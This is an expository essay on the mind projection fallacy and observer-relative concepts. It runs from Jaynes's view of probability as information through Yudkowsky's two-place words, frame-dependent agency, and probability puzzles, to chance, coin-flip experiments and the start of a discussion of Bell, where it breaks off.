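# The Mind Projection Fallacy and Observer-Relative Concepts: Probability, Optimization and Agency

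## What the mind projection fallacy is

The mind projection fallacy is the error of treating a feature of one's model of a thing, or of one's ignorance about it, as a feature of the thing itself. The American physicist Edwin T. Jaynes named it in the late 1980s. His main example was probability, which he took to express what a person knows about an event rather than a property of the event. Later writers applied the criticism to other concepts. When someone calls a system disordered, or says it has beliefs or a goal, one can similarly ask how much of the statement describes the system and how much comes from the person describing it.

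### Jaynes's two forms

Jaynes, in *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989), explained the name by a film projector. Marks on a small strip of film appear on the screen as real objects in motion. People do something similar with their thoughts, he argued: they suppose that what they have imagined is a real property of nature, or that their own ignorance shows some indecision on nature's part. A year later Jaynes, in *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), wrote the error out as a pair of bad inferences:

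- (A) from "I imagine it" to "it is a real property of nature";
- (B) from "I do not know" to "nature is indeterminate".

Jaynes wrote that this kind of reasoning, in physics and elsewhere, had vaguely troubled him for forty years before he realized in late 1987 that it was all the same mistake. He thought it had taken him so long because the mistake had no name.

Jaynes took an example of form (A) from the mathematician Mark Kac, who was trying to justify Boltzmann's equation, which describes how the positions and velocities of gas molecules change over time. In a simplified model, Kac could get such an equation only if the starting probability distribution for all the particles split into a separate distribution for each one. He found this philosophically peculiar and asked why nature should prepare such a strange distribution at time zero. Jaynes answered that nature prepares states, not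 distributions, which Kac took as a joke. Each molecule has a definite position and velocity, and the distribution describes the physicist's incomplete knowledge of them. If the distribution splits, that means only that learning where one molecule is would give the physicist no information about the others.

Jaynes thought form (B) came in with quantum theory. As an undergraduate, he had learned the statistics of identical particles from the argument that because we cannot tell the particles apart, they behave differently than if we could. This argument draws a conclusion about particles from a premise about physicists. He objected in the same way to the claim that some events have no cause, since an experiment could show only that no cause has been found, not that none exists.

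These objections count more against the inferences than against the conclusions. Experiments confirm that identical particles follow special statistics, and physicists have a better argument for this than the one Jaynes heard as a student. It is based on how a quantum state must behave when two such particles change places. A person can reach a true belief by projection, so finding the fallacy in an argument discredits the argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

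Both forms confuse two levels of statement. Jaynes used the philosophical terms "ontological" for statements about the world and "epistemological" for statements about someone's knowledge of it. "The coin landed heads 52 times in 100 tosses" is ontological, while "the next toss is likely to land heads" is, for Jaynes, epistemological. A failed prediction refutes a calculation meant to describe the world, but a calculation meant to give the best guess from certain information may still have been correct. In that case, the failure shows that the information left something out. Jaynes compared throwing out such a calculation because its prediction failed to disconnecting a fire alarm because the bell is annoying.

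Ordinary grammar makes the two levels hard to distinguish. *Bayesian Programming* reprints a 2003 warning from Jaynes that English has an almost universal tendency to disguise epistemological statements. "The road is probably icy" has the same form as "the road is steep", yet two people on the same road with different weather reports can reasonably disagree about the ice but not about the slope.

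### The oldest form

Jaynes's 1990 paper opens with belief in gods before turning to probability. Jaynes wrote that people who knew nothing of physical law but were aware of their own consciousness and will would naturally ask "who is causing it?", where an educated person asks "what is causing it?" They answered with one god for the weather, another for the seas and so on, each with a mind like a human one and the power to move matter by thought. Jaynes called this personification of nature the oldest device for dealing with ignorance and the first form of the mind projection fallacy.

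This is weak as history, because Jaynes cites no anthropology for it and his "primitive man" is largely imagined. But the passage shows that the idea included agency from the start. Someone who sees a will behind the storm is projecting onto the weather the one kind of cause they know firsthand, their own will.

Asking "who" can be reasonable. A person who hears a knock and asks who is there relies on the same model of a cause, and is usually right. Jaynes admired imagination, and counted Copernicus and Darwin among his heroes for having so much of it, but he wanted people to treat what they imagine as working hypotheses, to test and if necessary reject. By that standard, someone who predicts a machine's behavior by asking what it wants (the philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance) commits the fallacy only when they take the wanting to be part of the machine and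 have no test in mind that could show otherwise.

### The monster and the missing argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, extended the fallacy to cases that involve little or no ignorance. *Mind Projection Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. A creature with a different evolutionary history would be unlikely to find her attractive. Yudkowsky suggests that the artist probably never considered the alien's mind and treated attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, like her height, that the alien could see by looking at her.

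Yudkowsky, in *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008), then put the mistake in mathematical form. A function takes one or more inputs, which mathematicians call arguments, and returns a value. Attractiveness needs two arguments, somebody who admires and somebody to admire:

attractiveness(admirer, person) = a number, zero or more

The artist treats it as a function of one:

attractiveness(person) = a number, zero or more

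The mind projection fallacy is like asking whether a building is on the left or right side of the road without giving a direction of travel.

Filling in the missing argument resolves the puzzle. Yudkowsky calls the artist Fred and supposes that Fred's taste amounts to a fixed rule for scoring women by their curves, clothing and so on. The monster uses a different rule. The woman scores 5 by Fred's rule and 0.01 by the monster's, while a slime mould scores 3 by the monster's. Fred and the monster can agree on all these numbers. Programmers call this step currying, after the mathematician Haskell Curry. Giving a two-argument function one of its arguments produces a function of the other, so "plus", given 2, becomes "add 2". What looked like a single fact about the woman combines a fact about her, that she scores 5 by a certain rule, with a fact about Fred, that he chooses by that rule.

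Yudkowsky presents this as a generalisation of Jaynes's fallacy, but the two differ in what the observer contributes. In Jaynes's cases the observer contributes ignorance, which shrinks with more information, so a person who has seen the coin no longer needs a probability. Fred could learn everything about the woman, and her attractiveness would still depend on whose taste was in question. Learning more removes the observer's ignorance from a statement, but not the observer's interests or point of view.

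### Velocity as the plain case

Velocity has the same structure as taste and is a less distracting example. A passenger walks forward at 5 km/h through a train travelling at 100 km/h. She moves at 5 km/h relative to the carriage, at 105 km/h relative to the track, and not at all relative to the bag in her hand. Nothing about her makes one of these figures her real speed. In *Relativism about Truth Itself*, the philosopher Crispin Wright (2008) points to an everyday idiom for such cases: "there is no such thing as simply being" in motion. If the idiom sounds right when applied to a property, that property probably has an argument that speakers leave out.

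A property is *observer-relative* if there is no definite answer to whether a thing has it until someone specifies something about an observer: their information, their interests, the variables they have chosen or, in the passenger's case, the object they measure from. The *hidden argument* is the observer's contribution that a sentence leaves out. "She is moving at 105" omits "relative to the track", and "rain is likely" omits "given this morning's forecast". A *frame* is the full set of choices an observer must make before the question has an answer. An *invariant* is whatever stays the same in every frame.

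Velocity depends on a frame of reference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Space and Time* defines as a standard against which one can measure motion and rest. Judging whether something is an agent requires more choices than measuring velocity does. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) lists four that an observer must make before deciding whether a system such as a thermostat is an agent: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables to use in judging whether it is the source of its own actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

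In Newton's mechanics, observers in uniform motion relative to one another disagree about velocities but agree about forces, masses and accelerations. Christiaan Huygens made this point in 1656 by arguing that two bodies colliding on a smoothly moving boat affect each other just as they would on land. But to an observer measuring from a braking train, a loose suitcase speeds up toward the front of the carriage though nothing is pushing it. Acceleration is invariant among uniformly moving frames but not among all frames, so anyone who claims that a quantity is invariant should specify the frames.

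Astronomers had argued over whether the earth or the sun is at rest in the centre, but by Newton's laws no experiment could reveal absolute rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newton instead asked which body is closest to the centre of gravity of the whole system. The answer is the sun, whether or not the system as a whole is moving.

People leave out arguments for different reasons, usually without harm. Someone who says "it is raining" means here and now, and would say so if asked. But someone who called two events simultaneous in 1890 did not mean "relative to a frame" and would not have understood a request to specify one. In *Three Kinds of Relativism*, Paul Boghossian argues that such speakers were wrong about the world, because they meant a relation between two events, and the only relation that exists is between two events and a frame. Physicists had to discover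 this, since nobody could have learned it by studying what people meant. A speaker therefore commits the fallacy only if they believe no argument is missing.

Such a speaker can go uncorrected for years, because changing the hidden argument often makes very little difference. American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* suggests this as a possible source of the fallacy about coins. Replacing a full moon with a new moon in the gambler's background information hardly changes the odds of heads, so the gambler never notices that the odds depend on any information. Speed is similar, because everyone on a street measures it relative to the same road.

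### Relative, arbitrary and unreal

Velocity is observer-relative, but it is real, and an observer can't set it at will. People who learn that a property is observer-relative tend to conclude that it isn't real or that the observer can decide it.

A choice is arbitrary when there is no reason to prefer one option, as with kilometres and miles. Relative to the track, the passenger's speed is 105 km/h, and anyone who says it is 60 is wrong. The choice of frame is freer, since the laws of mechanics don't single out any uniformly moving frame as truly at rest, but people still have reasons to choose one over another. A driver who wants to know whether the car will stop before the crossing needs its speed relative to the road. Speed limits also apply to that speed, not to the car's speed relative to other vehicles.

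Abel and colleagues conflate depending on a frame with being arbitrary. They argue that agency depends on a frame, and they repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary. Their argument, which they describe as purely philosophical and do not formally prove, supports the weaker claim that the system alone does not determine the choice. They also ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and mention predictive or explanatory power as a candidate. But if one frame predicts better than another, an observer has a reason to use it.

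Something can be relative and still be real. A car's speed depends on the reference frame, but if two cars collide head-on at 50 km/h each, their closing speed is 100 km/h and the damage is the same in every frame. The weather god, by contrast, is unreal without being relative to anything.

Even a property that depends on minds can be a matter of fact. The philosopher John Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, uses "observer-relative" more narrowly, for features that depend on people for their existence. His rough test is whether the feature could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. Money is observer-relative because it could not have existed without them. The velocity of one rock relative to another depends on a frame of reference, but it could have existed without conscious agents, so it is not observer-relative in Searle's sense. A person who thinks the bill in Searle's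 hand is not a twenty-dollar bill is simply mistaken, he says, even though it is one only because people collectively accept it as one.

A claim does sometimes lose something when its hidden argument is stated. "Slavery is wrong" condemns slavery, but, as Boghossian observes, "slavery is wrong relative to moral code M" only reports what follows from M, and people with starkly opposed moral views could all accept it. "Simultaneous relative to frame F" loses much less, because it plays nearly the same part in explanations as plain "simultaneous" once did. Boghossian also requires, for this kind of relativism, that no value of the added argument be factually privileged over the rest. Velocity meets this condition, as far as Newton's laws go. Agency meets it only if no frame is better than another for reasons that lie in the system itself, which Abel and colleagues have not shown.

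## Probability as a description of what someone knows

Jaynes thought that a probability has a value only relative to a body of information, just as a velocity has a value only relative to a reference frame. An example with one coin and three observers shows how this works.

### One coin, three observers

Someone flips a coin and covers it with a hand. Ann knows that the coin is biased, but not which way or by how much. Ben knows that over many tosses it lands heads 70% of the time. Cara saw it land. Ann gives heads a probability of 1/2, Ben gives it 0.7, and Cara gives it 1 or 0, depending on which side she saw. Their probabilities differ because they know different things about the same coin. If Ben told Ann what he knows, her probability would change to 0.7 without any change in the coin.

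Ann's answer is the one people dispute. In *Probability is in the Mind*, Yudkowsky imagines a frequentist, someone who takes probabilities to be long-run proportions, replying that a biased coin can have any probability of heads except 1/2. But Ann is giving her probability for this toss, not estimating that proportion. Suppose she thinks the coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time and has no reason to favour either figure. Her probability of heads is the average, 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.5. Any other spread of possible biases gives the same answer if it is symmetric between heads and tails.

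Ann's probability of 1/2 doesn't capture everything she knows. Someone certain that the coin is fair would also say 1/2, and would still say it after seeing a head. But one head raises Ann's probability for the 70% hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.7, so her probability for a second head is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, quoted in FlowingData's *Probability does not exist*, likewise feels more justified in a 50–50 judgement about a coin he has examined than about one that a shady character pulls out.

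According to Yudkowsky's *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, Jaynes recommended always writing P(A | I), the probability of A given the information I, instead of P(A). Written this way, Ann's and Ben's probabilities no longer seem to contradict each other, because heads has probability 0.5 given her information and 0.7 given his, and each can accept both statements.

The information I usually includes far more than anyone writes down. Jaynes's textbook *Probability Theory* describes a policeman who sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery and immediately takes him for a thief. If policemen saw this scene several times a night and the man always turned out to be innocent, they would soon learn to ignore it.

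Yudkowsky gives a card puzzle in which people easily lose track of I. He draws two cards from the aces and twos of hearts and spades, so there are six possible hands. If he truthfully answers yes to "Do you have at least one ace?", that excludes only the pair of twos, and the probability that he has both aces is 1/5. If he truthfully answers yes to "Do you have the ace of spades?", three hands remain and the probability is 1/3, as it would be for the ace of hearts. These results seem paradoxical because anyone with at least one ace must have one of those two. They differ because the questioner who asked about spades has ruled out three hands, while the one who asked about any ace has ruled out only one. The questioners have different information, even if he is holding the same cards both times.

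### Reasoning against the direction of causes

If probabilities describe information, learning of a later event can change the probability of an earlier one. Jaynes pointed out that bones dug up in Wyoming make it almost certain that dinosaurs once lived, though digging them up did not cause dinosaurs to exist. He worked out a more exact example with events that happen at a steady average rate, such as the clicks of a radiation counter.

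Call the rate λ and let it be 2 events an hour. Assume that for someone who knows λ, what happens in one stretch of time is irrelevant to what happens in another. In a very short interval dt, the probability of an event is λdt. The probability of no events so far therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − λdt in each interval, which makes it e^(−λt) after time t. For events at n particular moments, one multiplies this by λdt for each event. Summing over all the moments at which n events could occur, in order, gives the Poisson distribution:

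P(n events in time t | λ) = e^(−λt) (λt)^n / n!

The average number of events is λt, so an observer who knows only the rate should expect 2 in the first hour.

Now suppose that the observer learns that 12 events occurred in the first three hours, but not when. Let m be the number in the first stretch, of length s, and N the number in the whole period, of length T. The product rule of probability allows one to write the probability of m and N together in two ways:

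P(m | λ) × P(N | m, λ) = P(N | λ) × P(m | N, λ)

The last term is the one the observer wants, and the Poisson formula supplies the other three. P(N | m, λ) is just the probability of N − m events in the remaining time T − s. Dividing both sides by P(N | λ) gives:

P(m | N, λ) = [e^(−λs) (λs)^m / m!] × [e^(−λ(T−s)) (λ(T−s))^(N−m) / (N−m)!] ÷ [e^(−λT) (λT)^N / N!]

The two exponentials on top multiply to e^(−λT), which cancels with the one below. The powers of λ on top multiply to λ^N, which also cancels. What remains is:

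P(m | N, λ) = [N! / (m! (N−m)!)] × (s/T)^m × (1 − s/T)^(N−m)

This is the binomial distribution for N independent trials that each succeed with probability s/T. With 12 trials and a probability of 1/3, the observer should now expect 4 events in the first hour instead of 2. The probability that the first hour had no events falls from 13.5% to 0.8%.

The rate no longer appears in the answer. Someone who believed it was 5 an hour would reach the same distribution as someone who knew nothing about the rate except that it was constant. In the model, only the rate influences how many events occur, but knowing it doesn't change the answer for an observer who already knows the total.

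The total is informative about the first hour because it includes that hour's events. An observer who knew the rate and learned only that 8 events occurred in the second and third hours should still expect 2 in the first. The example shows that a conditional probability need not measure a causal influence, since the total is excellent evidence about the first hour's count but did not cause it. Guessing a third of the total also works better in the long run, which is the test a frequentist would apply. Jaynes predicted from a rough argument that it would multiply the average squared error by 1 − s/T, here reducing it from 2 to 4/3.

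In his shorter example, the probability of 8 or more successes in 10 trials is 0.46. If the first 6 trials bring only 3 successes, the total can't exceed 7, so the probability is now zero. A frequentist may correctly answer that 46% of all such sets of ten trials still bring 8 or more, but the question was about this set. Someone who believes in physical chances can also accept that the probability is now zero, so the example doesn't settle whether such chances exist.

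### Why the number is not up to the observer

Ann cannot choose her probability freely, partly because her reasoning must be consistent. In *Plausible reasoning*, the opening chapter of his textbook, Jaynes designs an imaginary robot that gives each statement a number for how plausible it is. The numbers must change in the direction that agrees with common sense. The robot must use all its relevant evidence, reach the same answer by every valid route, and give the same numbers whenever it has the same knowledge. Jaynes held that only the rules of probability meet these requirements.

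The argument comes from the American physicist Richard Cox. Take three statements A, B and C. To find how plausible it is that all three are true, one can combine A with B and then bring in C, or combine B with C and then bring in A. The two results must agree. Cox expressed this as an equation and found that its solutions all amount to multiplication, after a change of scale:

P(A and B | I) = P(A | B, I) × P(B | I)

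This is the product rule used above. Similar reasoning about a statement and its denial shows that their probabilities must add up to 1.

Jaynes applied this to the "confidence factors" that some artificial intelligence programs of the 1980s attached to their conclusions. Programmers had three popular ways of combining two factors: taking the average, the product or the minimum. Averaging 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 two at a time gives 0.4 in one order and 0.55 in another. Multiplying ignores any connection between the statements, so combining "it is raining" with itself lowers its confidence factor from 0.5 to 0.25. Taking the minimum ignores how plausible the likelier statement is, so 0.3 and 0.9 give the same result as 0.3 and 0.4.

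Critics objected to Cox's assumptions, such as the smoothness of the combining function, though Jaynes noted that a later mathematician had removed the need for that one. In *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, Van Horn (2017) derived the same rules for finite sets of possibilities from four requirements that he considers simpler. Each requirement preserves some property of ordinary logic.

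A second argument uses bets. Suppose Dan gives heads and tails a probability of 0.6 each, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket on either side that pays a dollar if the coin lands that way. A bookmaker sells him one ticket on each side for a total of $1.20. Only one ticket pays out, so Dan loses 20 cents however the coin lands. If his two probabilities added up to 0.8, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from him for 80 cents and collect a dollar.

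The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti based his theory of probability on arguments of this kind. He is famous for saying that "probability does not exist". Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, explains that he was denying only that probability is an objective property of the world. The betting argument assumes that people will bet at the odds they believe in, and Dan could refuse to bet. But he can't avoid every decision with an uncertain result, and inconsistent probabilities can lead him to choose badly in those decisions too.

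Neither argument explains why Ann should say 0.5 rather than 0.9. A person who gives heads 0.9 and tails 0.1 is consistent, and no bookmaker can be sure of beating them. We have to compare the 0.9 with results to find fault with it. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

Half the coins in a sack land heads 70% of the time, and the other half land heads 30% of the time. Someone draws one coin after another and tosses each once, while three people give the probability of heads. Ann can't tell the two kinds apart and says 0.5 every time. Ben reads the kind off a label and says 0.7 or 0.3. Cara sees how each coin lands and says 1 or 0. All three are calibrated, although they disagree about every toss. Someone who always said 0.9 would not be calibrated, because only half the tosses come up heads.

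Ben and Cara know more than Ann, so their forecasts have smaller errors. A common way to score forecasts is to count heads as 1 and tails as 0, square the difference between forecast and result, and take the average. Cara scores 0, Ben 0.21, Ann 0.25, and the person who always says 0.9 gets 0.41. Ann can't improve on 0.25 without learning something about the coins. If most coins in the sack favoured heads, her 0.5 would be badly calibrated, but she couldn't have worked that out from what she knew.

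Many events happen only once, so there is no series of results to check a probability against. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, and neither result proves that a given probability was right. Yudkowsky nevertheless calls probability "subjectively objective" because it exists in someone's mind, but they can't change it by wishing. He compares this to a calculator adding 2 and 3, where the sum happens inside the calculator but is about numbers. Similarly, a person who works out that a ticket has one chance in a hundred million is thinking about tickets, not their own opinions. They may agree that a hopeful buyer's 0.9 probability of winning follows from the buyer's strange starting assumptions, and still not expect the buyer to win.

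Yudkowsky's other example is the ten trillionth decimal digit of pi, which he believed nobody had yet computed. It seems right to give each possible digit a probability of 1/10, though no random process is involved. But Cox's argument does not cover this example, because the digit follows from the definition of pi, and a reasoner who met Jaynes's requirements perfectly would already know it. A person says 1/10 because they have not done the calculation, and the rules of probability do not describe that kind of ignorance.

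### Whether the same information always gives the same probability

Yudkowsky accepts that other minds could start from different assumptions, and that anyone who judges those assumptions does so using their own. Jaynes went further in *Prior Probabilities* (1968), arguing that two people with the same information should have the same *priors*, the probabilities they hold before seeing the data. Such priors are subjective because they describe a state of knowledge, but objective in that they do not depend on anyone's personality. He was opposing a school of statisticians, led by Leonard Savage, that let people with the same knowledge choose different priors.

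Jaynes also thought that an experimenter's intentions should not affect the conclusions drawn from the data. In his 1990 paper, two medical researchers each treat 100 patients and cure 70. One had planned all along to stop at 100. The other had planned to continue until the cure rate was definitely above 60%. Standard methods can lead them to different conclusions because those methods also consider results the researchers could have obtained but did not. With Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, they reach the same conclusion if they share a prior, because under either plan the probability of their data is proportional to θ^70 × (1−θ)^30, where θ is the true cure rate. Statisticians who disagree with Jaynes care about the plan because it affects how often a method leads to wrong conclusions in the long run.

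Jaynes's requirement works well for Ann's coin. If she swaps the words "heads" and "tails", her information stays the same, so she must give both the same probability. When the information includes, for example, a known average, Jaynes used the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the most spread-out distribution that fits the information. The requirement is harder to apply when the possibilities form a continuum.

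In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely it is that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. According to the principle of indifference, possibilities deserve equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. But one can apply the principle in three ways:

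- If the midpoint is equally likely to be at any distance from the centre, the answer is 1/2, because half of those distances are short enough.
- If one end of the chord stays in place and every direction is equally likely, the answer is 1/3, because the triangle's corner covers 60 of the 180 degrees.
- If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the answer is 1/4, because the inner circle has a quarter of the area.

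Jaynes (1973) replied in *The Well-Posed Problem* that one can solve the problem by considering what Bertrand did not specify. Bertrand gave no size or position for the circle, so two people whose circles differ in size, or slightly in position, have the same information and must use the same distribution. Jaynes pictured the chord as a long straw tossed onto the floor. One straw can cross two overlapping circles, so the probabilities for one circle constrain those for the other.

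Changing the size of the circle rules out the distribution that gave 1/3. Under the remaining distributions, the chord's midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre with probability (r/R)^q, where R is the radius and q is a positive constant. The answer to Bertrand's question is therefore (1/2)^q, which is 1/2 when q = 1 and 1/4 when q = 2. Moving the circle sideways leaves only q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

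Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle, and 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction. Jaynes did not claim that thought alone could guarantee this match, since a precise enough machine could produce any distribution on a given circle. But straws that followed a different distribution would have to fall differently on neighbouring circles, and a person tossing them without careful aim lacks the skill to arrange that.

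Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups*, showed that the same symmetries can lead to any of Bertrand's three answers, depending on how the chord is selected. Where a straw lands doesn't depend on where the circle is, so moving the circle changes the chord. If someone instead picks a point on the rim and then a direction, the chord moves with the circle, and moving the circle sideways no longer rules out 1/3. Drory concluded that Jaynes had described straw-tossing mathematically. The experiment supports that description, but it can't show that "at random" means tossing straws.

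Drory's objection limits Jaynes's claim without refuting it. Someone who knows that an unskilled person tossed a long straw has good reason to assign a probability of 1/2, but someone who knows only that a chord was "random" lacks precise enough information to fix a distribution.

Jaynes admitted that he could not solve every problem of this kind. One of his examples asks how likely a mixture of water and wine is to be at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. The answer is 1/2 if all proportions of wine from one half to one are equally likely, but 1/3 if all ratios of water to wine from zero to one are equally likely. Jaynes suspected that the problem leaves so much open that no distribution can satisfy all its symmetries. The case fits Spiegelhalter's view, quoted in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), that numerical probabilities rest on judgements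 and often on doubtful assumptions.

Sometimes an apparent choice between priors comes from a vague description of what someone knows. In a 1968 paper, Jaynes considered a jar of an unknown chemical that may or may not dissolve in water. If every success rate θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, after one sample dissolves the probability that the next will is only 2/3. A chemist would be almost certain that it would. Jaynes derived another prior, proportional to 1/(θ(1−θ)), which puts far more weight near 0 and 1. He recommended it for someone who doesn't know whether both outcomes are possible, and the uniform prior for someone who knows they are. The total of Jaynes's prior is infinite, so it yields a proper distribution only after at least one success and one failure.

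With enough data, the choice between these two priors hardly matters. After 7 successes in 10 trials, the probability of another success is 0.67 with the uniform prior and 0.70 with Jaynes's. After 700 in 1,000, the figures are 0.6996 and 0.7000. But evidence can't correct a prior that gives zero probability to the true success rate and every rate near it.

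## Physical chance and where the probability argument stops

Jaynes held that every probability describes somebody's information. Radioactive decay is the usual reason for doubting this. A fluorine-18 atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying in the next 110 minutes, however long it has already lasted. Nobody has found anything that distinguishes the atoms that will decay first, and laboratories everywhere measure the same half-life. Many physicists take this 1/2 to be a *chance*, a probability that belongs to the physical set-up itself, regardless of what anyone knows.

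### Frequencies and propensities

Jaynes agreed that a frequency, such as the proportion of atoms that decay within 110 minutes, is a real property of the world that can be measured. But people also want probabilities for single events, and defining probability as frequency would not provide them, because a frequency belongs to a series.

In *The Propensity Interpretation of Probability* (1959), the philosopher Karl Popper imagined a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time. Someone throws it many times and mixes in two or three throws of a fair die. The frequency of sixes in the whole series is still about 1/4, but the probability of a six on a throw of the fair die is surely 1/6. Popper concluded that a probability belongs to the physical conditions that produce each result. He called it a *propensity*, a tendency to produce one result or another.

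Jaynes thought a few simple problems would have dissuaded Popper from the propensity theory. For example, an urn holds ten balls, four of them red, and someone draws two without replacement. If the first is red, the probability that the second is red is 3/9, because the first draw changed what was in the urn. If we learn only that the second ball was red, the probability that the first was red is also 3/9, though the second draw can't have affected the first. In the second case, a propensity theorist can't identify a tendency that the probability measures. The philosopher Paul Humphreys developed a similar objection in the 1980s.

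The objection works against the claim that all probabilities are propensities. A more modest propensity theorist can say that the urn and the blindfolded hand have a propensity of 4/10 to produce a red ball first, and that we infer the backward probability of 3/9 from propensities like that one.

### What a known chance should do to belief

The American philosopher David Lewis approached chance through its effect on belief. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), he proposed that anyone who knows the chance of an event should believe in the event to exactly that degree. He called this the Principal Principle:

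C(A | ch(A) = x and E) = x

C is a reasonable person's initial degree of belief, ch(A) is the chance of A at some time, and E is whatever else the person knows, as long as it is *admissible*. Information is admissible if it bears on A only by bearing on A's chance.

Suppose someone is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss, and then hears that it landed heads in 86 of the last 100 tosses. Lewis thought they should still believe in heads to degree 0.5, because the earlier tosses are evidence about the chance, which they are already certain of. But Cara, who watched the coin land in the earlier example, has inadmissible information and should ignore the 50%.

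Someone who doesn't know the chance should average over the possibilities. Ann did this with the biased coin, if we take 70% and 30% to be chances.

Jaynes could have accepted Lewis's principle and denied that it ever applies, since it covers how people should treat chances but doesn't show that there are any. De Finetti even proved that people can reason about a series of coin tosses without believing in chances. Someone who thinks that the order of heads and tails makes no difference, however long the series, has to reason as if the coin had a fixed but unknown chance of heads, whether or not they believe it has one. But the theorem is about what a person expects. It doesn't explain why fluorine-18 keeps decaying at the same rate, which people who believe in chances think needs explaining.

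Coins are a worse example of chance than atoms. Lewis thought that in a deterministic world every chance is 0 or 1. If a coin's motion as it leaves the thumb settles how it will land, its chance of heads is 0 or 1 from then on, and the familiar 1/2 must come from something other than chance.

### Why people agree about coins

In the simplest mechanical model of a toss, the coin starts heads up, spins about a horizontal axis, and lands in a hand at the height where it started. The result depends only on the number of turns, which is the rate of spin multiplied by the time in the air. The coin lands heads if that number is within a quarter turn of a whole number, and tails otherwise. The possible numbers of turns therefore fall into bands half a turn wide that alternate between heads and tails.

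Suppose someone's probability distribution for the number of turns rises to a single peak and then falls. On the way up, each band is at least as probable as the one before. If we add the probabilities of the heads bands and subtract those of the tails bands, most of the total cancels, and what remains can't exceed the probability of the last band before the fall. The same happens on the way down, but the remainder has the opposite sign. So the probabilities of heads and tails differ by no more than the probability of the most probable band. If that is 4%, the probability of heads lies between 48% and 52%, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

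One observer may expect the coin to turn about 10 times and another about 30. If neither can predict the number to within a few half-turns, both will give heads a probability near 1/2. Mathematicians call this argument the *method of arbitrary functions*, because almost any smooth starting distribution leads to the same answer. Henri Poincaré used it to explain why red and black come up equally often at roulette.

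The agreement ends when an observer knows enough about the number of turns. If the observer's distribution for that number is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of half a turn, the probability of heads is within 0.005 of 1/2. With a standard deviation of a quarter of a turn, the probability can be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.69, depending on the average, and with a twentieth of a turn it can be almost 1. Gill mentions in *Time, Finite Statistics, and Bell's Fifth Position* that one can buy a machine that controls a coin's launch so precisely that the coin nearly always lands the same way.

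The coin's mechanics determine the width of the bands. The spread of the distribution can represent either an observer's uncertainty about one toss or the real variation in a person's tosses, and the calculation is the same for both. This is why someone who knows very little about a toss can give a probability that closely matches the frequency. Agreement among observers is therefore poor evidence of physical chance, since they would agree just as much if the coin's every movement were determined.

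### 350,757 flips

Real coins also wobble. In 2007 the mathematicians Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out that a wobbling coin spends more of its flight with its starting side up. They estimated from high-speed recordings of 27 flips that a coin tossed by hand should land with its starting side up about 51% of the time.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, tested this with 48 people and 44 kinds of coin. Each person flipped a coin in runs of about 100. They picked the first starting side at random, caught the coin in their hand, recorded the result, and began the next flip from the side that had landed up. If they dropped the coin, they repeated the flip. They filmed themselves throughout, and some took part in coin-flipping marathons of up to 12 hours.

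The coins landed on their starting side in 178,079 of 350,757 flips, or 50.8%, which is about nine standard errors above 50%. Heads came up 50.0% of the time. Someone who knew the starting side and bet a dollar on each of 1,000 flips would win about $19 on average.

The rate ranged from 48.7% for one person to 60.1% for another, though the extremes came from people with relatively few flips. Without the four people with the highest rates, the overall rate was 50.6%. The rate also fell with practice, and Bartoš and colleagues estimated that about 10,000 flips might nearly eliminate the bias. People may learn to toss with less wobble, but the researchers could not rule out tiredness or lapses of attention as the cause of the fall. The participants also knew what the experiment was testing, and Bartoš and colleagues thought it unlikely, but possible, that someone had steered the results.

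The bias behind the 50.8% figure is a fact about coins and the people who toss them, and it existed before anyone looked for it. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides, and which one is facing up, has no reason to favour either and should give each a probability of 1/2. To do better, they need to know how people toss coins and how coins wobble.

Jaynes would have accepted this, since he thought frequencies were real and that people should use them when they know them. A propensity theorist would add that the bias comes from something lasting in how a person tosses, so it also helps predict their next toss. Both can believe that the coin's motion determines each result. We need to return to atoms to find a probability that might not come from ignorance of the details.

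### Jaynes's case against Bell

Physicists use quantum theory to calculate the probability that an atom will decay, but not when it will. Jaynes objected to concluding from this that nothing determines the time of decay. In textbook passages quoted in Toffoli's *Maxwell's daemon, the Turing machine, and Jaynes' robot* (2004), he wrote that our ignorance may be unavoidable in practice, but we do not know whether it is unavoidable in principle. He expected every schoolboy to know the true causes within a century.

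The physicist John Bell found a way to test part of this hope. Some experiments produce pairs of particles whose *spins* are linked. If two physicists each measure the spin of one particle in a pair, along the same direction, one always gets "up" and the other "down", however far apart they are. Each physicist gets "up" half the time.

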